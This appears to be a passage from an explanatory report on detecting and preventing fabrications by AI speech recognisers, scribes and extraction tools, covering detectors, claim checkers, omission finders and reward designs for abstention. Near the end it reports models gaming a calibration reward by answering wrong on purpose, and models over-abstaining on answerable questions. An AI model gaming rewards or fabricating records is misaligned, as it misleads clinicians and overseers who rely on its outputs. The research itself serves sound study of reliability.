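A hospital can't add a probe to a vendor's finished AI scribe, because a probe needs access to the model's activations. The vendor would have to build it in, or the hospital would have to run an open model itself, such as Whisper.

### Why most alerts can be false

When fabrications are rare, even a detector with good test scores can raise mostly false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain a fabrication, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

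| | Transcripts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| With a fabrication | 100 | 90 |
| Without one | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. The detector is still useful, because a reviewer who opened 585 recordings at random would expect to find only about six fabrications.

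Judging by its reported scores, the probe in the Whisper comparison has a false-alarm rate of about 8.5%. If that rate and its recall stayed the same at a prevalence of 1%, about 7% of its alerts would be correct. That share could be higher, since HALAS consists of unusually difficult clips and the probe may raise fewer false alarms on easy ones. Voxtral's attention detector has a false-alarm rate closer to 1%, which is why about two thirds of its alerts on VoxPopuli were correct even though only about 3% of those transcripts contained a fabrication.

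How a fabrication is defined also affects what a detector learns to find. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two recognisers on speech with accents, noise and other distortions. An automatic rule flagged transcripts that differed greatly from the correct text, and a language model then judged which of these were fluent inventions. Only 1 of 185 flagged transcripts from one recogniser and 8 of 116 from the other qualified. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes in short sentences, such as "pay tribute" for "paid tribute", so a detector trained on such flags would mainly learn to find mishearings.

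*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that uncertainty thresholds from a balanced test set can also fail in ordinary use, and recommends recalibrating the scores on data from the setting where people will use them. It also notes that a confident "I don't know" gets the same low uncertainty score as a confident fact. A low-uncertainty entry in a database could therefore be a well-supported value, an honest "I don't know" or a confident fabrication.

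### Keeping the signal from one stage to the next

A good signal is useless if the software drops it before anyone can act on it. In the earlier chain from recording to database, the recogniser gave "aspirin" 30% confidence but passed on only the plain text. Even if the extraction program then reports 99% confidence, the chance that the entry matches what the patient said is only about 0.30 × 0.99, or 30%.

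To prevent this, each stage would have to attach data to its output. A record of the aspirin allergy could look like this:

| | Word in the transcript | Field in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Value | aspirin | Allergy: aspirin |
| Origin | 4:12.3 to 4:12.9 in the recording | That word in the transcript |
| Confidence of this stage | 30% | 99% |
| Confidence back to the source | 30% | 30% |
| Alternatives | penicillin, ibuprofen | None |
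| Other signals | Loud noise, poor match with the sound | Inherited from the word |
| Status | Uncertain | Needs checking |

The word's confidence can be calculated by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, as in *Pisets*. Its match with the sound could be measured by forced alignment, in which a second program tries to fit the written word to the audio. Barański and colleagues used this in their experiments with non-speech sounds to look for speech sounds that fitted poorly or were too long or too short. In the later comparison on earnings calls, alignment alone had an AUC of only 60.8%, so it is better used as one of several signals. *Beyond Transcription* suggests including a probe's output with the transcript in the same way.

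The alternatives are worth keeping because the right answer is sometimes among them. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* tested nine language models and found that in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 20%. A clinician who sees "aspirin, or possibly penicillin" can ask the patient which one is right.

Raw token probabilities may be poorly calibrated, so the vendor should check them against an audit sample and adjust them. Multiplying the two stages' probabilities is only an approximation, but it prevents a high probability from the later stage from masking a low one from the earlier stage.

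The summarizer should link each sentence in a summary to every transcript word it depends on, and give the sentence the lowest confidence among the words that matter. If the "no" in "no chest pain" was barely audible, the whole statement is doubtful, even if "chest pain" was clear. An invented examination may have no words to link to, and a missing link is a warning. The summarizer could also invent a link, so the software should at least check that the cited words exist.

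Such a format would be most useful in products that delete the audio, because nobody can recalculate these signals once the recording is gone. A few numbers per word take up little space and would still let a doctor see that the allergy was a guess.

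## Can a second model check the output, with or without the source?

A hospital or archive usually can't access the signals inside a vendor's system, but it can run a separate model on the finished output. If that model has the source, it can look there for evidence supporting each statement. Without the source, it can only look for statements that seem implausible or conflict with something else on file. Most fabrications seem plausible and don't conflict with other records, so this check is likely to miss them.

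### Checking each claim against the source

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a patient's earlier notes support a summary of their hospital stay. A language model splits the summary into short claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." The software has already split the earlier notes into short facts in the same way. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts that are close in wording or meaning. A language model then compares the claim with those facts and gives a verdict with a written reason.

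The verdict can be "supported", "not supported" (the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it) or "not addressed" (the record doesn't mention it). For the claim about septic shock, the software retrieved nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason for the intubation, so the verdict was "not supported". Of the 29 other claims in the summary, 27 were judged "supported", one "not supported", and one, that the patient had been vomiting, "not addressed".

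Splitting a summary into separate claims can create errors. One summary listed several tests together, followed by the conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eyes, which that scan can't do. A true claim can also look unsupported if the software fails to retrieve the relevant passage. The number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts. Retrieval is less of a problem for a ten-minute consultation, since a model can read the whole transcript.

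The version of VeriFact published in NEJM AI agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the claims in AI-written summaries (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%), according to Fox and colleagues. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) compares this with 88.5%, the highest agreement among the clinicians. This comparison favors the software because the 88.5% measures agreement between individual clinicians, while the 93.2% measures the software's agreement with the clinicians' combined verdict, which removes many individual mistakes. Two clinicians who were each right 94% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree with each other only about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²).

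The 93.2% is also weak evidence that the checker catches fabrications, because the record supports most claims in these summaries. If the record supported 92% of them, a checker that passed everything would score 92%. The clinicians were also seldom unanimous that a claim was unsupported. In the 2025 preprint, when at least one of three clinicians marked a claim from an AI-written summary "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. A two-to-one split gives about the same rate, one agreeing pair out of three.

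The verdict "not addressed" best fits a pure fabrication, but one of the best configurations in the preprint never labeled a sentence from an AI-written summary that way and tended to label it "not supported" instead. A hospital should therefore open the record after either verdict.

People can do this check, but slowly. Chung and colleagues report that 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 claims, with three clinicians judging each one. That is about two and a half minutes per verdict, or more than an hour for a summary with 30 claims. A reviewer who receives the software's evidence with each verdict can go straight to the doubtful claims and read the relevant passages.

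Some software also rewrites claims that fail the check. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a language model checks each fact in an answer against retrieved passages, rewrites the false ones and checks again, up to three times. A scribe that did this would need to show its changes, or the reader wouldn't know which claims had been in doubt.

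### A transcript is not the recording

The hospital check treats the patient's record as true, so a mistake in the record can make a mistake in the summary look correct. A checker that relies on an AI transcript, as Nabla's does, has the same weakness. If the speech recogniser inserted "aspirin" by mistake, the checker returns "supported" and quotes the transcript as evidence, which makes the fabrication look better documented than it did before the check.

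The models that confirmed errors in the three-scribe audit also read transcripts, but those transcripts came with the collection of consultations, not from the scribes, so they didn't contain the scribes' transcription errors. A clinic has no such independent transcript. It can get some of the same protection by linking each claim to a moment in the recording that the reviewer can play, or by running another speech recogniser on the audio.

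### Finding what the note leaves out

A support check starts from the output, so it can't find omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges, models that read a transcript and a note and report problems, could find omissions if asked.

The researchers needed notes with known omissions. They couldn't rely on the clinician-written notes in public collections, because all 98 they examined differed materially from the matching transcripts, on average 7 to 11 times per note. They corrected these notes from the transcripts, then made copies with one change each. Because clinical notes often state the same fact more than once, only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. The final benchmark has 500 pairs of a clean note and a faulty one. The faulty note has an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content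 in the other 202.

Eight versions of a judge scored the notes. They differed in whether they were told to look for missing information, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether they answered once or eight times. When the fault was added or altered content, they scored the faulty note below the clean version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the fault was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

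A clinic has no matching note without the omission to compare against, so the judge model has to assess each note on its own. Of the versions that kept false alarms under 10%, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other versions flagged about 41% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean notes.

Fox and colleagues reason that an added sentence gives the judge something to look up, while an omission does not, so they reversed the task. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation. Another step removes weak entries and grades the rest by severity. A model then looks for each fact in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This check flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes.

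A cheaper version instructs one model to list the facts and check them in a single call. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean ones, and cost about 5 cents per note instead of 45. But it returns only a score, while the longer process identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can immediately check whether it matters.

The software has to act on individual facts instead of the share of listed facts a note contains, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes that share. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a smaller test set, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cutoff on the share, set to raise the same number of false alarms, caught 7.6%.

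Even when no trace of the fact remained in the note, the single-call version still missed 70 of 150 omissions. Both methods did worst when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example when a finding was missing from the examination section but the clinician's impression still referred to it. The longer process caught none of these 57 cases and the single call caught four. It's debatable whether such a note is faulty, since the information is still there, but the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a hurried reader or a program that extracts one section could miss it.

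The thresholds didn't carry over to real scribe notes. On 261 notes from the audit, the longer process flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those without a confirmed error. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Some of the flagged notes without a confirmed error may have had real omissions that the audit's strict reviewers chose not to count. With a new threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, so a buyer would have to set the threshold using its own notes.

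Listing source facts is also a poor way to find fabrications, because an output can contain every listed fact and still include an invented sentence. The longer process correctly ranked only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, worse than any of the eight ordinary judges. A clinic that wants to find both kinds of error needs a support check as well. If the list comes from an AI transcript, it can't include anything the recogniser dropped.

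### When two systems agree

Another way to check a transcript is to give the recording to a second recogniser and compare the two texts word by word. An office can do the same with two programs that extract data from invoices. If one recogniser writes "aspirin" and the other "penicillin", a person should listen to that part of the recording. If the two agree, the word is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

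Suppose noise completely hides a drug name after "I'm allergic to". From the preceding words, two speech recognisers both give penicillin a probability of 40%, aspirin 20% and four other drugs 10% each. If each chose at random in those proportions, they would write the same drug 24% of the time (0.4² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.1²). But if each writes the most likely drug, both write "penicillin" every time. They agree because they learned the same language patterns from similar text, although neither could detect the drug name in the recording.

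Several studies have found that language models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

All 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions, while the majority vote failed on 15.7%. In about nine tenths of the majority's failures, then, at least one model had the right answer. An office would therefore do better to treat disagreement as a warning than to let the majority overrule the minority. However, 15 models would also disagree about many correct answers, and two models would expose fewer errors.

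*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more often when the models come from the same developer, share a base architecture, or are individually more accurate. Using the two most accurate models may therefore give less protection than their separate error rates suggest. AI judges have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors tend to coincide, but found that no fixed method of combining verdicts worked best in every case it considered.

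These studies used text, but there are reasons to expect shared errors in speech recognition too. Some newer recognisers were trained on transcripts that Whisper produced, so they may have learned its fabrications. Similar designs could also cause shared errors. Sayed and colleagues examined two separately trained recognisers with the same type of encoder but different decoders. In both, skipping the encoder's last block changed nearly every transcript, while skipping middle blocks had little effect. The two recognisers therefore share a weak point, but the experiment doesn't show that they fail on the same recordings.

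A recogniser that fails differently from Whisper may be a better check on it than one that is almost as accurate. If Whisper outputs a fluent sentence where Wav2Vec2 outputs garble or nothing, the sentence is worth checking. But Wav2Vec2 also makes many ordinary mistakes, so comparing every word would raise far too many false alarms. Comparing only whether both models found recognisable speech would be better, though this would need testing.

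### An invoice without the page

If the source is gone, software can still check whether the output makes sense. Suppose a printed invoice lists 12 boxes of paper at £14.50 (£174.00) and three toner cartridges at £89.00 (£267.00). The subtotal is £441.00, tax at 20% is £88.20, and the total is £529.20. A smudge covers the due date and the order number. An extraction program might make these errors:

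| Extracted value | Possible check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 boxes of paper | 17 × £14.50 is £246.50, not £174.00 | Caught |
| Due date 31 November | November has 30 days | Caught |
| Due date 30 November | None | Missed |
| Order number 48213 | Look up the order | Caught if no such order exists or its contents differ |

The arithmetic works because an invoice contains the same information more than once. It can also recover a missing value. If the quantity of paper were illegible, dividing the line total of £174.00 by the unit price of £14.50 would give 12. The database should then mark the 12 as calculated, since nobody read it on the page.

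A program that tends to produce plausible invoices can also make an arithmetic check miss errors. If the supplier had mistakenly printed a total of £592.20, the program might "correct" it to £529.20. The figures would then add up, and the office wouldn't discover that the supplier had asked for the wrong amount.

### A note without the recording

Clinical notes have less arithmetic to check. The following hypothetical note, from a telephone consultation on 2 March 2026, has errors like those in the scribe audit:

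| Line in the note | Possible check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chest clear on examination | Nobody can examine a chest by telephone | Caught |
| Temperature 13.7°C | Impossible in a patient who is talking | Caught |
| Pain began on 9 August 2026 | The date is after the consultation | Caught |
| Allergies: aspirin | Compare with the patient's prescriptions | Caught if the patient takes aspirin |
| No family history of heart disease | Compare with earlier notes | Missed if they don't mention it |

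A conflict with another record doesn't show which record is wrong. If a new note lists an aspirin allergy but older records show the patient taking aspirin for years, the patient may have recently reacted to it. Agreement can also mislead, because an earlier AI-drafted note may have wrongly added the allergy.

For transcripts, Barański and colleagues mention a check that looks for phrases speech recognisers often write when nobody is speaking. It could catch "thanks for watching" in a medical transcript, but it isn't designed to flag an invented drug name.

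A language model can apply medical knowledge in addition to fixed rules. Fox and colleagues gave one of their judge models 300 clinical texts without any source. Physicians had labelled an error in 156 of them. The judge found 51.3% of the faulty texts and flagged 10% of the correct ones. If 5% of an organization's notes had errors like these, about one alert in five would be right. All the errors in this test were clinically wrong statements, so the result doesn't show that the judge could find a false but medically reasonable statement.

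### Guessing from style

Some detectors learn from examples to classify a text as altered or unaltered, without seeing its source. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on 12,013 news items in English, Russian and Kazakh. Some items were original articles, and a language model had rewritten the others to add fabrications, contradictions or distortions. The researchers turned the items into synthetic speech and transcribed it, to test detectors on text, audio and transcripts.

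Speech recognition errors generally made detection harder. In English, where about 7% of the transcribed words were wrong, the detector ReMBERT's F1 score, averaged over altered and unaltered items, fell from 86.0% on text to 81.5% on transcripts. In Kazakh, where 34% of the words were wrong, it fell from 87.6% to 78.2%. Another detector, mDeBERTa, lost less than two points in every language.

The study can't show whether audio works better than transcripts, and Aristombayeva and colleagues decline to compare them. One model almost never called an item altered in either test, so its accuracy was close to the share of items that were unaltered. It was right on 83.4% of the Kazakh audio items, about 85% of which were unaltered, and on 27.9% of the transcripts, 28% of which were unaltered. Some models may also have received only the beginning of the longer recordings.

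The detectors partly learned to recognise machine-written text. When a language model rewrote true Russian articles with instructions to keep every fact, the share flagged rose from 35.2% to 100% for ReMBERT and from 22.1% to 58.6% for mDeBERTa. A detector that behaved like ReMBERT would be useless on clinical notes from an AI scribe, which are all machine-written.

### A proofreader for radiology reports

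Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested a source-free check in ordinary hospital work. The language model DeepSeek-R1 received only the examination details, findings and impression (the radiologist's conclusion) from each report, without the X-ray or scan.

In a test on 100 reports with 64 planted errors, the model found 60.9% of the errors, or 84.4% after it received six example reports. With the examples, about 92% of its alerts were correct. Shen and colleagues then ran that version on 800 real reports that nobody had yet reviewed. It flagged 207, and senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of them, a precision of 56.5%. Precision probably fell partly because errors were less common than in the test, where half the reports contained one. Of the 90 false alarms, 17 suggested changes that could still have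 improved the report. The researchers give no recall for the 800 reports, so the share of real errors the model missed is unknown.

Omissions were the most common type of confirmed error, with 56 cases, even though AI judges are poor at finding omissions in clinical notes. Omissions are easier to find in a radiology report because it has two parts that should match. If the findings describe a fracture and the impression doesn't mention it, the omission can be found by using the findings as a source for the impression. But if the radiologist overlooks the fracture and both parts omit it, the report is consistent and only the image can reveal the error.

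Radiologists, not AI systems, wrote these reports, and the confirmed errors included slips such as typing "left" for "right" in one place. An AI system that drafts a whole report at once may contradict itself less often. If it invents a fracture in the findings and repeats it in the impression, this kind of proofreader has no contradiction to flag.

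## Can training reward a model for saying what it could not hear, read or find?

A separate checker can catch an invented allergy only after the scribe has written it. It would be better if the scribe wrote "[inaudible]" in the first place, and developers may be able to train it to do so. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Whether the model learns to leave gaps therefore depends on how highly the grader scores them.

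A model usually earns nothing for saying that it could not hear, read or find something. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common scoring rules, a model never scores better by declining to answer than by guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than a blank. In the earlier example of a drug name drowned out by a slamming door, "penicillin" had a 40% probability given the preceding words. Writing it would earn 0.4 points on average, while writing "[inaudible]" would earn none.

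Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks each response from 1 to 10, and the marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may get a lower mark than a fair answer that contains a fabrication. Letting a model search for documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still raise its score when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

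### Putting a price on errors

The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than a blank. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −λ, the expected reward for answering is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The chance of being right has to be above 50% when λ = 1 and above 90% when λ = 9. With a 40% chance of being right, "penicillin" would now have an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under the lower penalty and 0.4 − 5.4 = −5 under the higher one, so a blank would score better in both cases.

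Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions. A threshold *t* corresponds to a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). (For 75% this gives 3, although their paper prints 2.)

Just telling a model that wrong answers lose points seems to do little to make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, allowed them to abstain, and announced penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which are now old, so current models may respond better.

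Training with the penalty worked much better. The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained far more often on hard puzzles (60–95%) than on easy ones (5–10%). They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics:

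| Penalty for an error (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The first step removes almost half of the errors while lowering the share of right answers by about one percentage point. Going all the way to λ = 10 withholds roughly three right answers for every error it avoids. That is worthwhile for drug allergies if someone can replay the recording, but not for small talk.

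In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the simplest version of this reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when it also received retrieved documents. The second column, which follows from the reward, shows the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

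| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, same as an error | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training for accuracy alone got the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. With accuracy-only scoring, abstaining and inventing a wrong answer both score −1, so a comparison between them favors neither. If abstaining scores 0 instead, it becomes the better response.

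On a set of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the 0 reward abstained 84.5% of the time and gave a wrong answer the other 15.5%. The model trained for accuracy alone was wrong nearly every time.

### Too many blanks, or none

Training a model on examples of abstention can make it abstain on questions it could have answered. In an older method, R-Tuning, developers collect questions that a model never gets right and train it to answer those with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on CRAG and then gave it school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. Their own model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

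Penalties can have the same effect. With λ = 20, the logic-puzzle model abstained on everything. The model with λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point in training, but this had fallen to about 10% by the end.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why some models never recover. They gave a right answer 1 point, a fallback such as abstaining *c* points and an error 0, so answering scores more on average when the chance of being right is above *c*. They also trained a small network in a standard way on a maze with a distant goal and a safe square that was easy to reach. When the safe square was worth 0.1 points, the network hardly ever went there. At 0.3 or more, it soon went there every time and stopped trying to reach the goal.

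The training signal for an outcome shrinks as the outcome becomes rarer. Suppose a model abstains 98% of the time, is right 1% of the time and wrong 1% of the time, and the reward for abstaining is *c* = 0.4. In a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome, the training signal for right answers is their probability times the amount by which their reward exceeds the average, or 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), which is about 0.006. Training therefore barely changes the model's behaviour, even though the model would earn more reward by answering the questions it can solve.

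Arora and colleagues therefore maximize a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) log P(right) + *c* log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm of a small probability changes steeply, so in the same example the push towards right answers is about 0.59, a hundred times stronger. The software has to estimate this push from a handful of sampled responses, and a right answer can only help if at least one of them contains it. If each response has a 1% chance of being right, a set of eight would contain no right answer 92% of the time. The researchers found that more samples per task helped.

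They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful". On AIME, a difficult competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 points. With that instruction, the model solved fewer than one problem in five and abstained on most of the rest. In the computer game Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, rewarding safe play raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4%. Standard training with the same fallback reward produced a model that never won and never hit a mine.

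The opposite failure is a model that never abstains during training, so there are no abstentions to reward. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe this problem with their own scoring rule, which gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for an error and 0 for a blank. If all eight sampled responses are answers, raising *t* lowers every score by the same amount. Training uses only the differences between scores, so the higher penalty has no effect. They also cite Jha and colleagues, who found limited exploration in open-ended tasks.

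A speech recogniser trained on transcripts that almost never contain "[inaudible]" would have this problem. Its developer would probably have to train it first on examples of correct gap markers, so that some of its sampled transcripts contain one, and only then use rewards to adjust how often it uses them.

### Rewarding an honest confidence figure

A model could also give its best guess along with a confidence figure, and leave the reader or other software to decide whether to use it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence *q*. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

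*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last form shows that the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. If "penicillin" has a 40% chance of being right, a model that writes it gets an average reward of 0.16 if it states 40%, and −0.09 if it states 90%. The highest average reward for an answer is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. "Aspirin", with a 20% chance, could get an average of at most 0.04.

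The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training for correct answers. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after ordinary training. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced the gap to 34 points.

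These figures are less useful for finding errors than they seem. The stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 69%. The ordinarily trained model's token probabilities were far too high, but they ranked its answers slightly better, at 72%. On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model's confidence was off by an average of 21 points, so its "80%" can't be taken at face value on an unfamiliar task.

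Small changes to the reward can also teach a model to fail on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared a range of rewards. If the reward is only the squared-error part, an honest 40% guess earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the maximum. If the reward includes 1 point for a right answer but doubles the squared error, the deliberate mistake is still better whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Their results for Qwen2.5-3B, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, agree with this:

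| Reward | Right, easy questions | Right, medium | Right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The doubled version made no visible difference on one set of mathematics problems but cut accuracy to almost zero on another, so a developer can't rule the problem out with a single test. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that avoid the problem but punish overconfidence and underconfidence differently. As the theory predicts, these rewards generally shifted the models' confidence in the intended direction. A developer could use such a reward to make a scribe err on the side of doubt.

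### Does the model have to make the decision?

Two papers from October 2026 question whether a model needs special training to abstain from answering. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to answer correctly, then used a separate confidence estimate to withhold doubtful answers.

The methods were compared only at equal answer rates, which makes the comparison fairer. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right makes fewer errors than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might do just as well on the 5% it is most confident about. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the two-step method with a probe on the model's activations averaged an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. It was better in 17 of 27 comparisons, so the methods are close.

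TruthRL did better than filtering an untrained model mostly because it gave more right answers. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for a filter based on semantic entropy.

The two-step method is easier to adjust, because changing the threshold changes how often the system answers. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, its answer rate moved by less than five points in eight of nine settings. In the CRAG results above, the same change in rewards moved it by 18 points. The difference may be partly because only the CRAG test supplied documents.

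Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to predict which of Qwen3-14B's answers were right, without changing the model itself. On TriviaQA questions, a simpler confidence filter had released 20.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The selector released 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. But on a second dataset, 43.0% of the answers the selector released were wrong, and it would have scored better by releasing none. In twelve reinforcement learning runs, none of the changes tested gave a consistent improvement.

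In mathematics, by contrast, Arora's and Mohamadi's teams both found that training a model to abstain worked better than putting a threshold on RLCR confidence. That may be because stated confidence is a weaker signal than a probe, or because a model can detect a failed calculation while it works. It's too early to say which approach would suit transcripts. A separate selector does have the practical advantage of letting a clinic set a stricter threshold for allergies than for the patient's holiday plans.

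### True answers without evidence

Most of these experiments ask for facts that a model may remember or pose problems that it can solve, and the grader checks the response against the true answer. A transcript, by contrast, should contain "penicillin" only if someone says it in the recording, however likely the word is.

An error penalty alone doesn't enforce this. In the earlier example of the patient who can't have amoxicillin, the context made "penicillin" 95% likely. Writing it would be a fabrication, even though it would usually be true, but with λ = 9 it would still score 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points on average. The penalty would have to exceed 19 for leaving a gap to score higher.

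The modified HotpotQA is the closest of these experiments to a source with known gaps. Damani's team gave the model eight paragraphs per question, after removing none, one or both of the two it needed. They still counted the original answer as right, so a model could earn the reward by remembering or guessing what the missing paragraph said. Tan's version made questions harder by removing relevant paragraphs, and the model trained only for right answers got 21.0% of the hard questions right. A scribe that behaved this way would write notes in which some of the true statements had no basis in the consultation.

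Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the information should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or give a speculative answer with confidence near 0%. For transcripts and records, the first is clearly better. "Not enough information" is a claim about the source that someone can check against it, but a speculative "penicillin" looks like a recorded allergy as soon as another program drops the confidence figure.

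A simple test is to remove the source and see what the system writes. The right output is then known in advance to be an empty transcript, or "not stated" in every field. Whisper and the vision-language models failed this kind of test in the experiments with noise clips and unreadable microfilm, where they invented text.

Neither experiment trained the models to do better, but there is some evidence that caution learned on one task carries over to others. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. The model's abstention score (F1) rose from 47% with a fairly bold instruction to 68% with the most cautious one. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 59%.

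A system can pass the empty-source test and still guess at a single drowned-out word, so a tester should also remove small pieces of the source. Silencing only the answer about allergies in an otherwise clear recording would show whether a scribe marks the gap. If the system fills in a form, the tester could delete the one sentence about smoking from the source and check whether the field changes to "not stated".

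Developers should also be careful about rerunning a system when it abstains. Mohamadi's team did this with their logic-puzzle model and raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%, because another attempt sometimes finds the solution. But no number of attempts will recover a word that the recording doesn't contain. If a recogniser correctly marks the gap 90% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one guess, and software that keeps the first answer would put that guess in the note.

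### A reward for gap markers

To reward gap markers properly, the grader has to know what the source contains. One possible scoring rule for a single word or field is:

| | Model writes content | Model writes a gap marker |
|---|---|---|
| Source contains it legibly or audibly | +1 if right, −λ if wrong | −μ |
| Source does not | −λ, even if the guess is true | +1 |

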